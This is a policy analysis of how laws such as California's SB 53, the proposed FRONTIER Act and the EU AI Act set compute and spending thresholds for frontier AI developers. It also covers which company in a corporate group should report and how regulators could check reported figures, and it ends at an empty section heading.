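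They also point to risks that no single model creates. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic discovery that would let a rival state build powerful models. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system, or combine a very capable general model with a weaker one that contains dangerous biological knowledge. A law that applies to each model separately could miss all of these risks, as well as the compute spent on experiments. A larger training run also doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI's Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model.

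Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could choose another sum, or count only spending on compute. A covered developer would disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, and major decisions in between, so the law would not have to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

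They expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible for which companies lead, but less plausible for how much they spend. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training run has historically grown about threefold a year. A developer that spent $40 million in 2026 and tripled its spending each year would pass $1 billion in 2029.

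Groups might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. They add that evasion would be obvious because there are so few developers, by their count five to ten in the United States.

### The case against ordinary company tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". They argue that a test based on company size could miss small companies that build influential and possibly risky models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and could cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

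However, they warn only against customary measures, such as the number of employees, that ignore what is particular to the AI industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan would measure spending on advanced AI research, which would leave out most of a car manufacturer's budget. The two works agree that company-wide revenue or headcount is a poor guide to frontier AI.

Bommasani and colleagues also say that training compute should not be the only test, because algorithms improve quickly, different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and compute does not reflect how many people use a model. They prefer to use it as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. For safety rules, they see more promise in tests of what a model can do and in measures of its effects, such as the number of commercial users. But neither could trigger a report before training, because a developer can measure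 a model's capabilities only after developing it and its effects only after people start using it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether it is worse to miss cheap models from small companies, as a spending test does, or to miss risky work that large companies do without a very large training run, as a compute test does.

**An industrial conglomerate** has annual revenue of $40 billion. Over three years it has spent $300 million on AI, mostly to adapt other companies' models for its factories. A revenue test would cover it, which supports the California objection. A compute threshold would not cover it, and neither would the Carnegie spending test, since the conglomerate spends only about $100 million a year on AI.

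A start-up could spend $3 billion on AI development in two years and earn $20 million. If it spent all that time on experiments, a compute threshold wouldn't cover it until it started its first large training run. A revenue test could miss it for years. This example gives the strongest support to Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which would apply as soon as the company planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

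A small developer that has spent $40 million over three years could train a capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on the outputs of a stronger one. The spending test would miss this developer, as Bommasani and colleagues would predict, but so would compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The same problem arises with DeepSeek, since none of its models is among the 33 that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP. Bommasani and colleagues' example therefore counts as much against compute thresholds as against company thresholds.

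Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have a very good answer for dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. In Europe, the Commission can designate such a model after considering the factors in Annex XIII of the AI Act, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. That power helps once officials know about a model, but it does not give them an early report.

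A company threshold helps more when a large developer trains a small model. OpenAI would be above the Carnegie threshold whatever the size of o1-mini, so the law could require the company to report on all its models.

### How the FRONTIER Act combines the tests

The FRONTIER Act first applies a threshold of 10^26 operations to a model, then applies thresholds to the group's revenue and AI development spending over 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For the top tier, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

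Averaged over three years, the tests for a large developer are about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. The revenue test is therefore easy for an established business to meet, but not for the start-up. Even after a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and $3 billion of spending, the start-up would still be an ordinary frontier developer under the bill, and would not have to register or send quarterly summaries until its revenue passed $50 million.

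California's SB 53 bases its extra duties on revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million a year for the group, about 30 times the yearly average in the federal bill. The conglomerate would become a large developer under SB 53 if one of its subsidiaries trained a single model above 10^26 operations. Anthropic has proposed a test that a developer can meet through either revenue or spending.

The table applies these approaches to the three developers. It assumes that the conglomerate has now trained its own model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, for about $196 million, and that the start-up has completed its run. The last column keeps the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold and dollar amounts but replaces "and" with "or", to show the effect of Anthropic's approach.

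| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | FRONTIER Act with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate | Large | Frontier developer, but not large | Large |
| Start-up | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large | Large |
| Small developer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Changing "and" to "or" would cover the start-up, but also the conglomerate, whose revenue has little to do with AI. Keeping only the spending condition would cover the start-up without the conglomerate. Congress may want the revenue condition for yearly audits, which a company without income might struggle to afford. The revenue condition makes less sense for a compute report, which costs little compared with $1 billion of spending.

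The spending test has problems too. The bill counts money "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, whether the group treats it as an expense or as an investment, but does not mention the cost of serving customers. Suppose a group buys $3 billion of chips and uses 30% of their time for training and the rest for serving customers. If it counts only the training share, it has spent $900 million and stays below the threshold. If it counts the whole purchase because it bought the chips to develop AI, it has spent three times the threshold.

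The 36-month window can also give odd results. If a group bought $1.2 billion of chips for training on 15 March 2027 and spent little afterwards, the purchase would count on 1 March 2030 but not on 1 April. The group could then stop being a large developer while it was still training models on those chips.

The FRONTIER Act also attaches its main duties to frontier models, even for developers it classifies by spending. A large developer's safety framework has to cover each of its frontier models. A small reasoning model like o1-mini would fall outside that requirement if it took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, however much the group had spent. The bill uses company size to decide which developers have heavier duties, but it does not regulate everything those developers do, which is what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

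Compute reporting would work better with separate model and group tests. Any developer that expects to train a model above the compute threshold should give notice of that run. Any group that spends more than a set amount on AI should report its computing capacity, whether or not it has trained such a model. A company may therefore have to file only one of the two reports.

### Thresholds that can only rise

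The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold and the sums of money by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and publish the decision and its reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation appeared.

Raising the threshold would greatly reduce the number of covered models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 released models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 27 will have passed 10^27. If Congress mainly wants to track the few largest runs, a power to raise the threshold is enough.

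A threshold that only Congress can lower is not enough if Congress wants to track models with a particular dangerous capability. At the rate of algorithmic progress mentioned earlier, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. The bill tells the Under Secretary to choose the thresholds that best separate models that pose catastrophic risk from those that don't, and to account for advances in efficiency. After such an advance, that standard could call for a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary could not set.

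Cheaper compute would weaken the spending test in a similar way. At the March 2026 rental price, $1 billion pays for about 6 × 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If prices per chip-hour stayed the same, $1 billion would pay for about 2.8 × 10^27 operations three years later, so a group could do more than four times as much training without becoming a large developer. But prices may change, and they rose in the six months before March 2026.

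There is a reasonable argument for letting an agency raise the threshold but not lower it. Small developers then know that the agency cannot extend the law to them without a vote in Congress, which matters because audits and licensed assessors are expensive. The argument is much weaker for reporting, which a regulator could extend to smaller models at little cost. According to Kumar and Manning, the EU's AI Office can move its threshold in either direction. Congress could allow the same for compute reports alone, perhaps with a minimum threshold of 10^25 operations.

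The bill also does not let the Under Secretary change the measure itself, though Bommasani and colleagues recommend allowing such changes. The Under Secretary could not, for example, add a test based on the number of users or on the compute used to run a model.

### Compute spent when people use a model

Developers train a model once but may run it trillions of times. Generating one answer takes far less compute than training the model, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the total compute for running a widely used model, known as inference compute, can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

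Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula in the previous section, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. If customers then generate 10 trillion tokens a day, the model uses another 10^24 FLOP every day. After 100 days it has used 10^26 FLOP in operation, none of which counts towards a training threshold.

A developer's ability to spend extra compute on a single problem matters more for risk than heavy use, which does not by itself make a model more capable. A 1,000-token answer from this model takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model instead makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and the developer selects the best, the answer takes 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. The model's training compute is the same in both cases, though the second method may solve problems that the first cannot.

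*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute per answer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the reduction in training compute will differ from task to task. The paper also surveys the European threshold, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference, though the Commission's rule on private synthetic data is a partial exception.

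A group total could include the compute used to run models, but only if the law defined it that way. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would probably count spending on AI systems that do research for the developer, since that research is part of AI development. It would probably leave out spending on chips used to answer customers' questions. A measure of the group's total computing capacity would include both, and the group would not have to classify each chip by use.

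Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. In a separate analysis, it put OpenAI's use for all three at around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Researchers without access to company records can produce only a rough range like this, but the company could presumably give a much more accurate figure.

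Even a complete group total would omit some use of the group's models. When a developer lets anyone download a model, other people run it on their own chips, and the developer may not know how much compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Reports from those five would not cover the rest, including any compute that other companies use to run models the five have released.

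## Which company in a group should report?

A reporting rule has to specify what to count, which groups to cover, and which single company is responsible for the figure. American and European lawmakers have mostly left the last of these to the definitions in their texts, and these definitions differ in how far a duty extends beyond the company that trains the model.

### Affiliates, covered persons and providers

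California's SB 53 has the broadest definition of an affiliate. It includes any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, "directly or indirectly", according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A laboratory's affiliates are therefore its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, however many holding companies lie between them.

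The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a narrower definition. A company is an affiliate if it "controls another entity through an intermediary", or if it is controlled by that entity or shares a controlling owner with it, also through an intermediary. The definition does not mention direct control, so on a literal reading, a parent that holds a laboratory's shares itself is not an affiliate of the laboratory, but would become one by putting a holding company in between.

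This wording is in the sponsors' text of 22 July 2026, the day before the bill was introduced (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Unless the official print differs, the introduced bill leaves out direct control. This looks like a drafting error, since American securities rules have long used the formula "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries" and the bill seems to have lost the first half. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the size tiers as "measured with affiliates" and gives no reason to exempt direct parents. A court might well prefer the broader reading, but a developer near a spending threshold would argue for the literal one. Adopting California's definition would remove the ambiguity.

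Both texts count affiliates only when adding up money. The training test applies to a single "person" in California and a single "entity" in the federal bill. A group's money matters only if one company in it passes that test, so a group can spend billions and still have no large developer in it.

The exact wording matters when two subsidiaries train the same model in turn. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model can cross 10^26 operations even if neither company used that much compute. Under SB 53, the second company could argue that it is not a frontier developer, because the law defines one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the company used only a fraction of it. This argument would be weaker under the FRONTIER Act, which does not specify whose compute counts.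 Either text might cover the first company for having "initiated the training" of a frontier model, though that company could argue that its own work ended below the threshold.

California has an early chance to fix this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider how early a company can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test that counted training by a company's affiliates would be simpler and easier to verify, because nobody would need to know how a group had divided a training run among its subsidiaries.

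The rule that BIS proposed in 2024 did not mention affiliates. Its "covered U.S. persons" included companies organised under American law, "including foreign branches" (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). A branch is legally part of the company and a subsidiary is a separate company, so an American developer would have had to report a training run by its London branch but not one by its London subsidiary.

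The definition also included people in the United States. A memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss gives this as "any person located in the United States", but the proposed text adds "(individual)" after "person". The definition therefore seems not to have covered a foreign company that owned a data centre in Texas, although it would have covered the company's staff there. Two American sister companies that each owned half of a cluster with a speed of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second could each have claimed to possess only 0.6 × 10^20, below the threshold.

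Under the EU's AI Act, a company can be the "provider" of a model that another company developed, as long as it places the model "on the market under its own name or trademark", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If one company builds a model for another to sell, the seller is the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider in a corporate group can therefore be a sales company that has never trained a model.

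The Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A group can therefore owe the duty even if it keeps the model to itself. However, if a developer explicitly rules out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes the provider. A group could exploit this exception by having its American laboratory rule out EU use and letting a European sister company integrate the model. The sister company would then owe the Commission a compute figure that only the laboratory could calculate.

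### One group under the present texts

An invented group shows how these definitions work together. Parent, a privately held Swiss company, directly owns all the shares of two other companies, Lab and Cloud. Lab, an American company, designs and trains models. Cloud, an Irish company, owns a cluster in Texas that can perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, and sells the group's models in Europe under Parent's trademark. Parent also owns half of Venture, an American company. An unrelated drug maker owns the other half, and each owner appoints half of the board.

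Lab pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP on Cloud's chips. Venture then adds reinforcement learning with 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the past 36 months, Lab has spent $700 million on AI development, not counting payments to Cloud. Cloud has spent $500 million on chips for Lab's training, and Venture has spent $60 million.

In California, Lab and Venture can each argue that they never used 10^26 operations. If both succeed, the group has no frontier developer for the state to regulate, whatever the group's revenue.

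Venture is easier to cover under the FRONTIER Act, because it finished a model that had taken more than 10^26 operations. But neither owner controls Venture alone, so it may have no affiliates, and its own $60 million is far below the large tier. Lab could be covered as the company that started the training. Its tier would then depend on the faulty definition of "affiliate". If Cloud's spending counts, the total is $1.2 billion, above the $1 billion threshold. On the literal reading, Cloud's spending does not count, because Parent owns both companies without an intermediary, and Lab stays at $700 million.

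Under the BIS proposal, Lab would have had no run to report. Cloud owned a large enough cluster but was not an American company. BIS could have argued that Lab had "come into possession" of the cluster by renting it, but the text did not address rentals.

The European threshold is low enough that one of the group's companies has to notify the Commission. Cloud places the model on the market, but Parent owns the trademark and could be said to have had the model developed. The Commission would have to decide from the facts which of them must notify.

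### Four ways to assign the duty

A legislature that wanted one dependable report from this group could choose among four designs.

| Who reports | Who holds the data | Whom the regulator can fine | If the parent is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company, for itself | Each company has its own part, and none has the total | Each company, for its own report | Domestic companies still report, but foreign affiliates' work is missing |
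| The company that trains the model | It knows the model and the schedule, but may lack chip records and others' work | The training company | Little changes if the training company is domestic |
| The ultimate parent | It has few records but can order subsidiaries to supply them | The parent | The regulator may have to collect through the parent's local assets |
| One company that the group names | It depends on what the others must supply | The named company, and others if the law says so | The group names a domestic company |

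If every company reports for itself, no company has to rely on another's figures. But if a threshold of 10^26 operations applied to each company separately, no company in the invented group would have to report. Without the threshold, the regulator would receive Lab's 8 × 10^25 operations, Venture's 3 × 10^25 and Cloud's chip-hours. It would have to work out that the first two figures are for the same model and that Cloud's chip-hours measure the same computation as Lab's operations.

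If the training company must report, the duty falls on Lab, which knows the model's size, the training dates and its own utilisation. However, Lab cannot order its parent or sister company to do anything, and it may know little about Venture's work. The rule also needs a way to decide which company reports when two train the same model. A reasonable choice would be the company with the largest planned share, which is Lab, with 73%.

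The ultimate parent can best make subsidiaries cooperate, because it can replace their directors. Parent can do this at Lab and Cloud, but at Venture it needs the drug maker's agreement. A foreign parent is also harder to punish. The United States could impose a reporting duty on a Swiss company, but if Parent ignored a fine, the government would probably have to collect from its American assets, such as its shares in Lab. Secrecy law in the parent's country might also limit what it could send.

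The last design lets the group choose which company reports and tell the regulator. Parent could name Lab and have Cloud and Venture supply their figures, so that officials deal with only one company. But a group could name a shell company with no money and no access to records. The law would have to set conditions on the choice and provide a default for groups that don't choose. Two existing reporting systems show how to do this.

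### How tax authorities do it

The first is country-by-country tax reporting, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed under Action 13 of its project against profit-shifting. A multinational group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million reports its revenue, profit, tax and employees in each country. The OECD published model legislation in 2015, and countries have adopted it with variations. The procedure has five steps:

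1. The ultimate parent files one report with the tax authority in its home country, within 12 months of the end of the financial year.
2. If the home country does not require the report or cannot share it, the group may name a member in another country as a substitute for the parent.
3. Each subsidiary tells its own tax authority which company will file, and where, normally by the last day of the financial year.
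4. The authority that receives the report passes it to the other countries where the group operates, under exchange agreements.
5. If the parent has no duty to file, or the exchange does not work, a country may require a local subsidiary to file instead. A group with several subsidiaries there can choose one of them.

The fifth step works only if a local subsidiary has the group's data, which it may not. The EU's version of the rules requires the subsidiary to ask its parent for the data. If the parent refuses, the subsidiary files what it has and tells the authority about the refusal. An honest subsidiary can therefore comply, and officials learn where the missing figures are.

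Much of this procedure would transfer to compute, but local filing, the last resort in the tax system, would have to come first. Governments have no agreements to exchange compute reports, so a report filed in Switzerland would not reach the US government. The tax calendar is also far too slow. For a financial year that ends on 31 December 2026, the parent can file as late as 31 December 2027, while a frontier training run can start and finish within a quarter.

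The notices from subsidiaries are the most useful part. They take almost no effort to prepare, and they expose disagreements early. If Lab told the regulator that Parent would file, and Cloud said Lab would, officials could sort out the confusion before the report was due.

### How Australia does it

Australia's National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act of 2007 puts the reporting duty on a "controlling corporation", an Australian company with no Australian holding company. The controlling corporation reports for itself and its subsidiaries, even if a foreign company owns the whole group, so an Australian regulator always has a domestic company to deal with.

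The company with "operational control" of a facility, such as a mine or a power station, is responsible for it. Operational control means the authority to introduce and carry out the facility's operating, safety and environmental policies, and only one company can have it at a time. If several companies share a facility and none has the most authority, they can nominate one of themselves.

The controlling corporation then compares its totals with one set of thresholds for the group and another for single facilities. The group thresholds have long been 50,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, measured as carbon dioxide, or 200 terajoules of energy produced or consumed. The facility thresholds are half as high. A group above its threshold reports on all its facilities, while a smaller group with one large facility reports only on that facility. A compute rule could apply separate tests to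 models and groups in the same way. The corporation registers by 31 August, two months after the Australian financial year ends, and reports by 31 October.

Because the Australian definition of a group stops at the national border, a foreign parent can own two Australian companies that belong to separate groups. If no Australian holding company owns both, each is a controlling corporation, and neither has to add the other's emissions to its total. An American compute rule with the same definition would let Parent create a second American laboratory beside Lab and keep their compute totals separate. The rule could prevent this by treating all domestic companies under the same ultimate parent as one group and requiring them to name one filer.

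### A designation procedure for compute

Combining the two systems would give a procedure along these lines:

1. Before a run above the threshold, the group names a domestic reporting entity. It must have access to the training records and enough assets to pay a fine, or a guarantee from a company that does.
2. Every domestic member that trains models, owns a large cluster or sells the models sends the regulator a short notice with the reporting entity's name.
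3. The other members must give the reporting entity their figures, and it files one report with a separate entry for each model and each contributor.
4. If a foreign member refuses to supply its figures, the reporting entity files the rest and identifies the member that refused.
5. If the group names nobody, the duty falls on the domestic company with the largest planned share of the training.

The nomination would stay in force until the regulator confirmed a replacement, so a group could not change its reporting entity just before a deadline.

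In the invented group, Lab would be the natural choice and the default. It would report 8 × 10^25 FLOP for itself and 3 × 10^25 for Venture, and name Cloud as the owner of the chips. Cloud is Irish, so American law might not be able to compel it to supply records directly, but Lab could get the chip-hours from its bills. If the drug maker did not want Parent to see how Venture uses its compute, Venture could send its figure straight to the regulator, marked with the model's name, and Lab's report would refer to it.

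The group would need lawyers to draft the agreements, and its companies would have to keep compatible records. That is a real cost for a small group, but only groups above the threshold would bear it, and every design except separate reporting requires companies to share figures in some form.

### Representatives and disclosure statements

A group may have no company in the country that requires the report. The EU deals with this through authorised representatives. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint one "by written mandate" before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The Act's exemption for open-source models also applies to this requirement.

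The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, supplies information to the AI Office and cooperates with it, according to a summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Steptoe adds in *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) that the mandate must let officials deal with the representative in addition to the provider, or instead of it. Representatives can also submit notifications of models with systemic risk, which go through the online platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's page for providers.

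If Lab were the provider of the group's model, it could appoint Cloud, which is already in Ireland, as its representative. An outside law firm could also serve, but it would know only what the provider told it. A representative cannot force a developer to hand over its figures. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end its mandate and inform the AI Office. The Office is then warned but loses its local contact, so the arrangement works best when the developer wants to comply.

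South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar requirement for foreign AI companies that have no address or place of business in the country and whose revenue or number of Korean users exceeds a level set by decree. These companies must appoint a domestic agent in writing and notify the Ministry of Science and ICT. The agent's tasks include submitting the results of the risk management that the Act requires for the largest models. If the agent breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the company's own, so a developer cannot shift the blame to a small local firm.

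The FRONTIER Act's registration rules do not require a representative. A large developer's disclosure statement lists three contacts, and the primary contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries". That role does not require the person to be in the United States or to have access to compute records. A foreign developer could list three contacts who all work outside the United States, for example in its Zurich office.

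The ownership section is more useful, but it describes only the companies and people above the developer. Since Lab is privately held, its statement should name Parent and the larger investors behind it. Cloud and Venture own no part of Lab, so they would not appear, even though one supplied the chips and the other did more than a quarter of the training. A reader would therefore not know to ask them about compute. A short list of the affiliates that train or sell models or own clusters would fill this gap.

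### What counts as control

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on the word "control" without defining it. Control usually means the power to decide how a company is run, normally through a majority of votes or the right to appoint most of the directors. On that test, neither Parent nor the drug maker controls Venture.

An ownership test set at 50% or more would instead put Venture in both owners' groups. The Stop Shells Act, a bill on export controls, uses this threshold. It would apply a restricted company's licence requirements to any subsidiary the company owns at least 50% of, directly or indirectly, according to congress.wiki's *Stop Shells Act*. American banking law sets a lower threshold, presuming control from 25% of a class of voting shares.

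An ownership percentage is easy to apply, but it can miss control through a chain of companies. If Parent owned 60% of a holding company that owned 60% of Lab, Parent could decide the vote at both levels. Its economic share of Lab would be 36%, so a test that multiplied the percentages would leave Lab outside the group. A percentage also misses control through contracts, such as when a minority investor can veto the budget.

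Ball and Ramakrishnan name several doctrines that let courts treat related companies as one. Courts can "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owner, but this usually requires some abuse of the company form. Bankruptcy courts sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law's "integrated enterprise" test is based on whether companies share management, operations, ownership and control over staff. These doctrines are flexible, but courts apply them after a dispute has begun, and a developer needs to know before training starts which company must report.

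The simplest starting point is the group's consolidated accounts, in which a parent combines its own figures with those of the companies it controls. The OECD's tax rules use the same approach. Large groups already prepare these accounts, and auditors check which companies belong in them. Joint ventures like Venture are the main weakness, because accounting rules generally keep them out of both owners' consolidated figures. Australia's solution would work here. The two owners would nominate one group to report Venture's compute, and if they failed to agree, Venture would report for itself.

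### A sale in the middle of training

Suppose that Parent sells Lab to an American company, Buyer, when Lab has completed 4 × 10^25 of its planned 8 × 10^25 FLOP. In Australia, when control of a facility changes during the year, each corporation reports emissions for the period in which its group had control. This works for emissions because the reports add up to the year's total, but a training threshold applies to a model's total compute. If each owner reported only the operations from its own period, Parent and Buyer would each report 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither would report the full 8 × 10^25. The running total should therefore carry over when the model changes owners.

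If Parent were responsible for the report, a sale in the middle of the run would pass the duty to a company that had never seen the records. If Lab were responsible, the same people would keep reporting from the same records, and only the name of the ultimate parent would change. This is a strong argument for naming the training company as the reporting entity whenever the group has a choice.

Buyer might purchase only the half-trained model and leave Lab with Parent. Buyer would then need Lab's records to know how much compute had already gone into the model, and the law could make handing them over a condition of the transfer. The BIS proposal partly addressed this problem by including a company's "legal successor" in its definition of a company. A firm that absorbed Lab in a merger would therefore have inherited Lab's duty to answer questions. Buying a single model does not normally make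 the buyer a successor in that sense.

If Lab were a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, selling the whole company would change its ownership, so it would have to renew its disclosure statement by the day of the sale. The bill's size tiers depend on what a developer "together with its affiliates" has spent over 36 months, but the bill does not specify whether a company must have been an affiliate when it spent the money. If Lab were not already a large developer and Buyer had spent $2 billion before the purchase, Lab might become one at the start of the next month, or it might count only what Buyer spent after the sale. One sentence in the definition could clarify whether the earlier spending counts.

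### Liability for a missing or false report

The penalties in the FRONTIER Act's reporting section apply to the developer, and the section does not require affiliates to supply figures. If Cloud gave Lab a false number of chip-hours, Lab would be the company at risk of a penalty. The bill bans false statements in transparency reports only when a developer makes them knowingly, and it protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Lab could probably defend itself, but the section would not hold Cloud responsible for the error.

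Joint and several liability would close that gap. The regulator could collect the whole fine from any of the liable companies and leave them to divide it among themselves. A group would gain nothing by naming an empty company, and a foreign parent's American subsidiaries would all have a reason to press the parent for the figures.

The objection is that joint liability can punish a company for something it could not prevent. Lab has no authority over Parent, and fining Lab for Parent's failure to report would also hurt Lab's lenders and any minority shareholders. Fining Venture would be even more unfair, because the drug maker would bear half the cost.

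A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The reporting entity would be liable for filing on time and for its own figures, and each contributor would be liable for the figures it supplied. The ultimate parent would be liable for the whole fine if it had withheld information or if the reporting entity could not pay. Other subsidiaries would pay only if they had helped cause the failure. For example, Venture would be liable for an error in its own figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but not for one in Lab's figure of 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

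## How can a regulator check the figures?

A regulator has to show that a figure is false before it can penalise anyone for it, and some parts of a compute report are much easier to test than others. Outsiders can often establish where a cluster is, who owns it and roughly how large it is, because it is a building full of machines that someone bought, installed and connected to a power supply. They can sometimes tell when it was busy, but rarely how many operations went into a particular model, because the same chips drawing the same power could be training the declared model, training an undeclared one or answering customers' questions.

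The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives a more optimistic assessment, listing the amount of compute and its division between training and use among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. But its methods include audits that need the developer's cooperation, and the Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

### Cloud providers' customer records

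A cloud provider's records show a customer's chip-hours, the type of chip and the networking. The chip-hour count should be nearly exact, since both sides have money at stake. The error in a compute estimate comes from utilisation, which the bill does not show. At the usual 20% to 60% utilisation, 100 million H100-hours could produce from 0.7 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold.

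The records also give some evidence of a training run, such as thousands of networked chips working steadily for weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that used power, network and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, a classifier would mislabel 50 of 1,000 large jobs, possibly more than the number of frontier training runs among them.

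Each provider sees only its own part of a customer's computing, so the regulator would have to add up records from several providers. Cloud records are also weak evidence when a group owns its data centres. In the invented group, Parent controls both Cloud, which writes the bill, and Lab, which receives it.

### Customer identification since 2023

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same for cloud companies. Providers would identify customers above a compute threshold, keep records, and report those that matched "high-risk" profiles set by the government. The proposal was partly a response to a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, because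 a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time but cannot recall an exported one.

Executive Order 14110 adopted a version of this idea. It called for American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this, but it appears not to have issued a final one, and the order is no longer in force.

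The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stronger arrangement that computer scientists are discussing. A developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would check that notice before giving access to a large cluster. This would help most with developers that fail to report at all, since they could not rent the chips, but it would not affect a developer that trains on its own chips.

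### The interim rule of November 2026

BIS addressed cloud customers again, this time through export controls. Its interim final rule appeared on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, certain other countries under US arms embargoes, or Macau.

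The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 at the assumed peak of 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives 750. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier training.

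The rule creates three kinds of record:

- Exporters must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the centre cannot or will not supply it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- Suppliers must report monthly on chips they send without a licence to American-headquartered groups in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents, which include the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.
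- Exporters must file an online report to use an exemption for data centres that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

None of these records shows how much compute anyone has used. A data centre's operator has to know how much capacity it provides to the restricted companies, but the rule does not require it to count their operations or identify their training runs. BIS could still use the names of ultimate parents in the monthly reports to add up what a group's subsidiaries receive in the five countries. An American developer that trains on chips in the United States has nothing to report under the rule.

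The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services. Congress has not passed the bill.

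### Chip sales and locations

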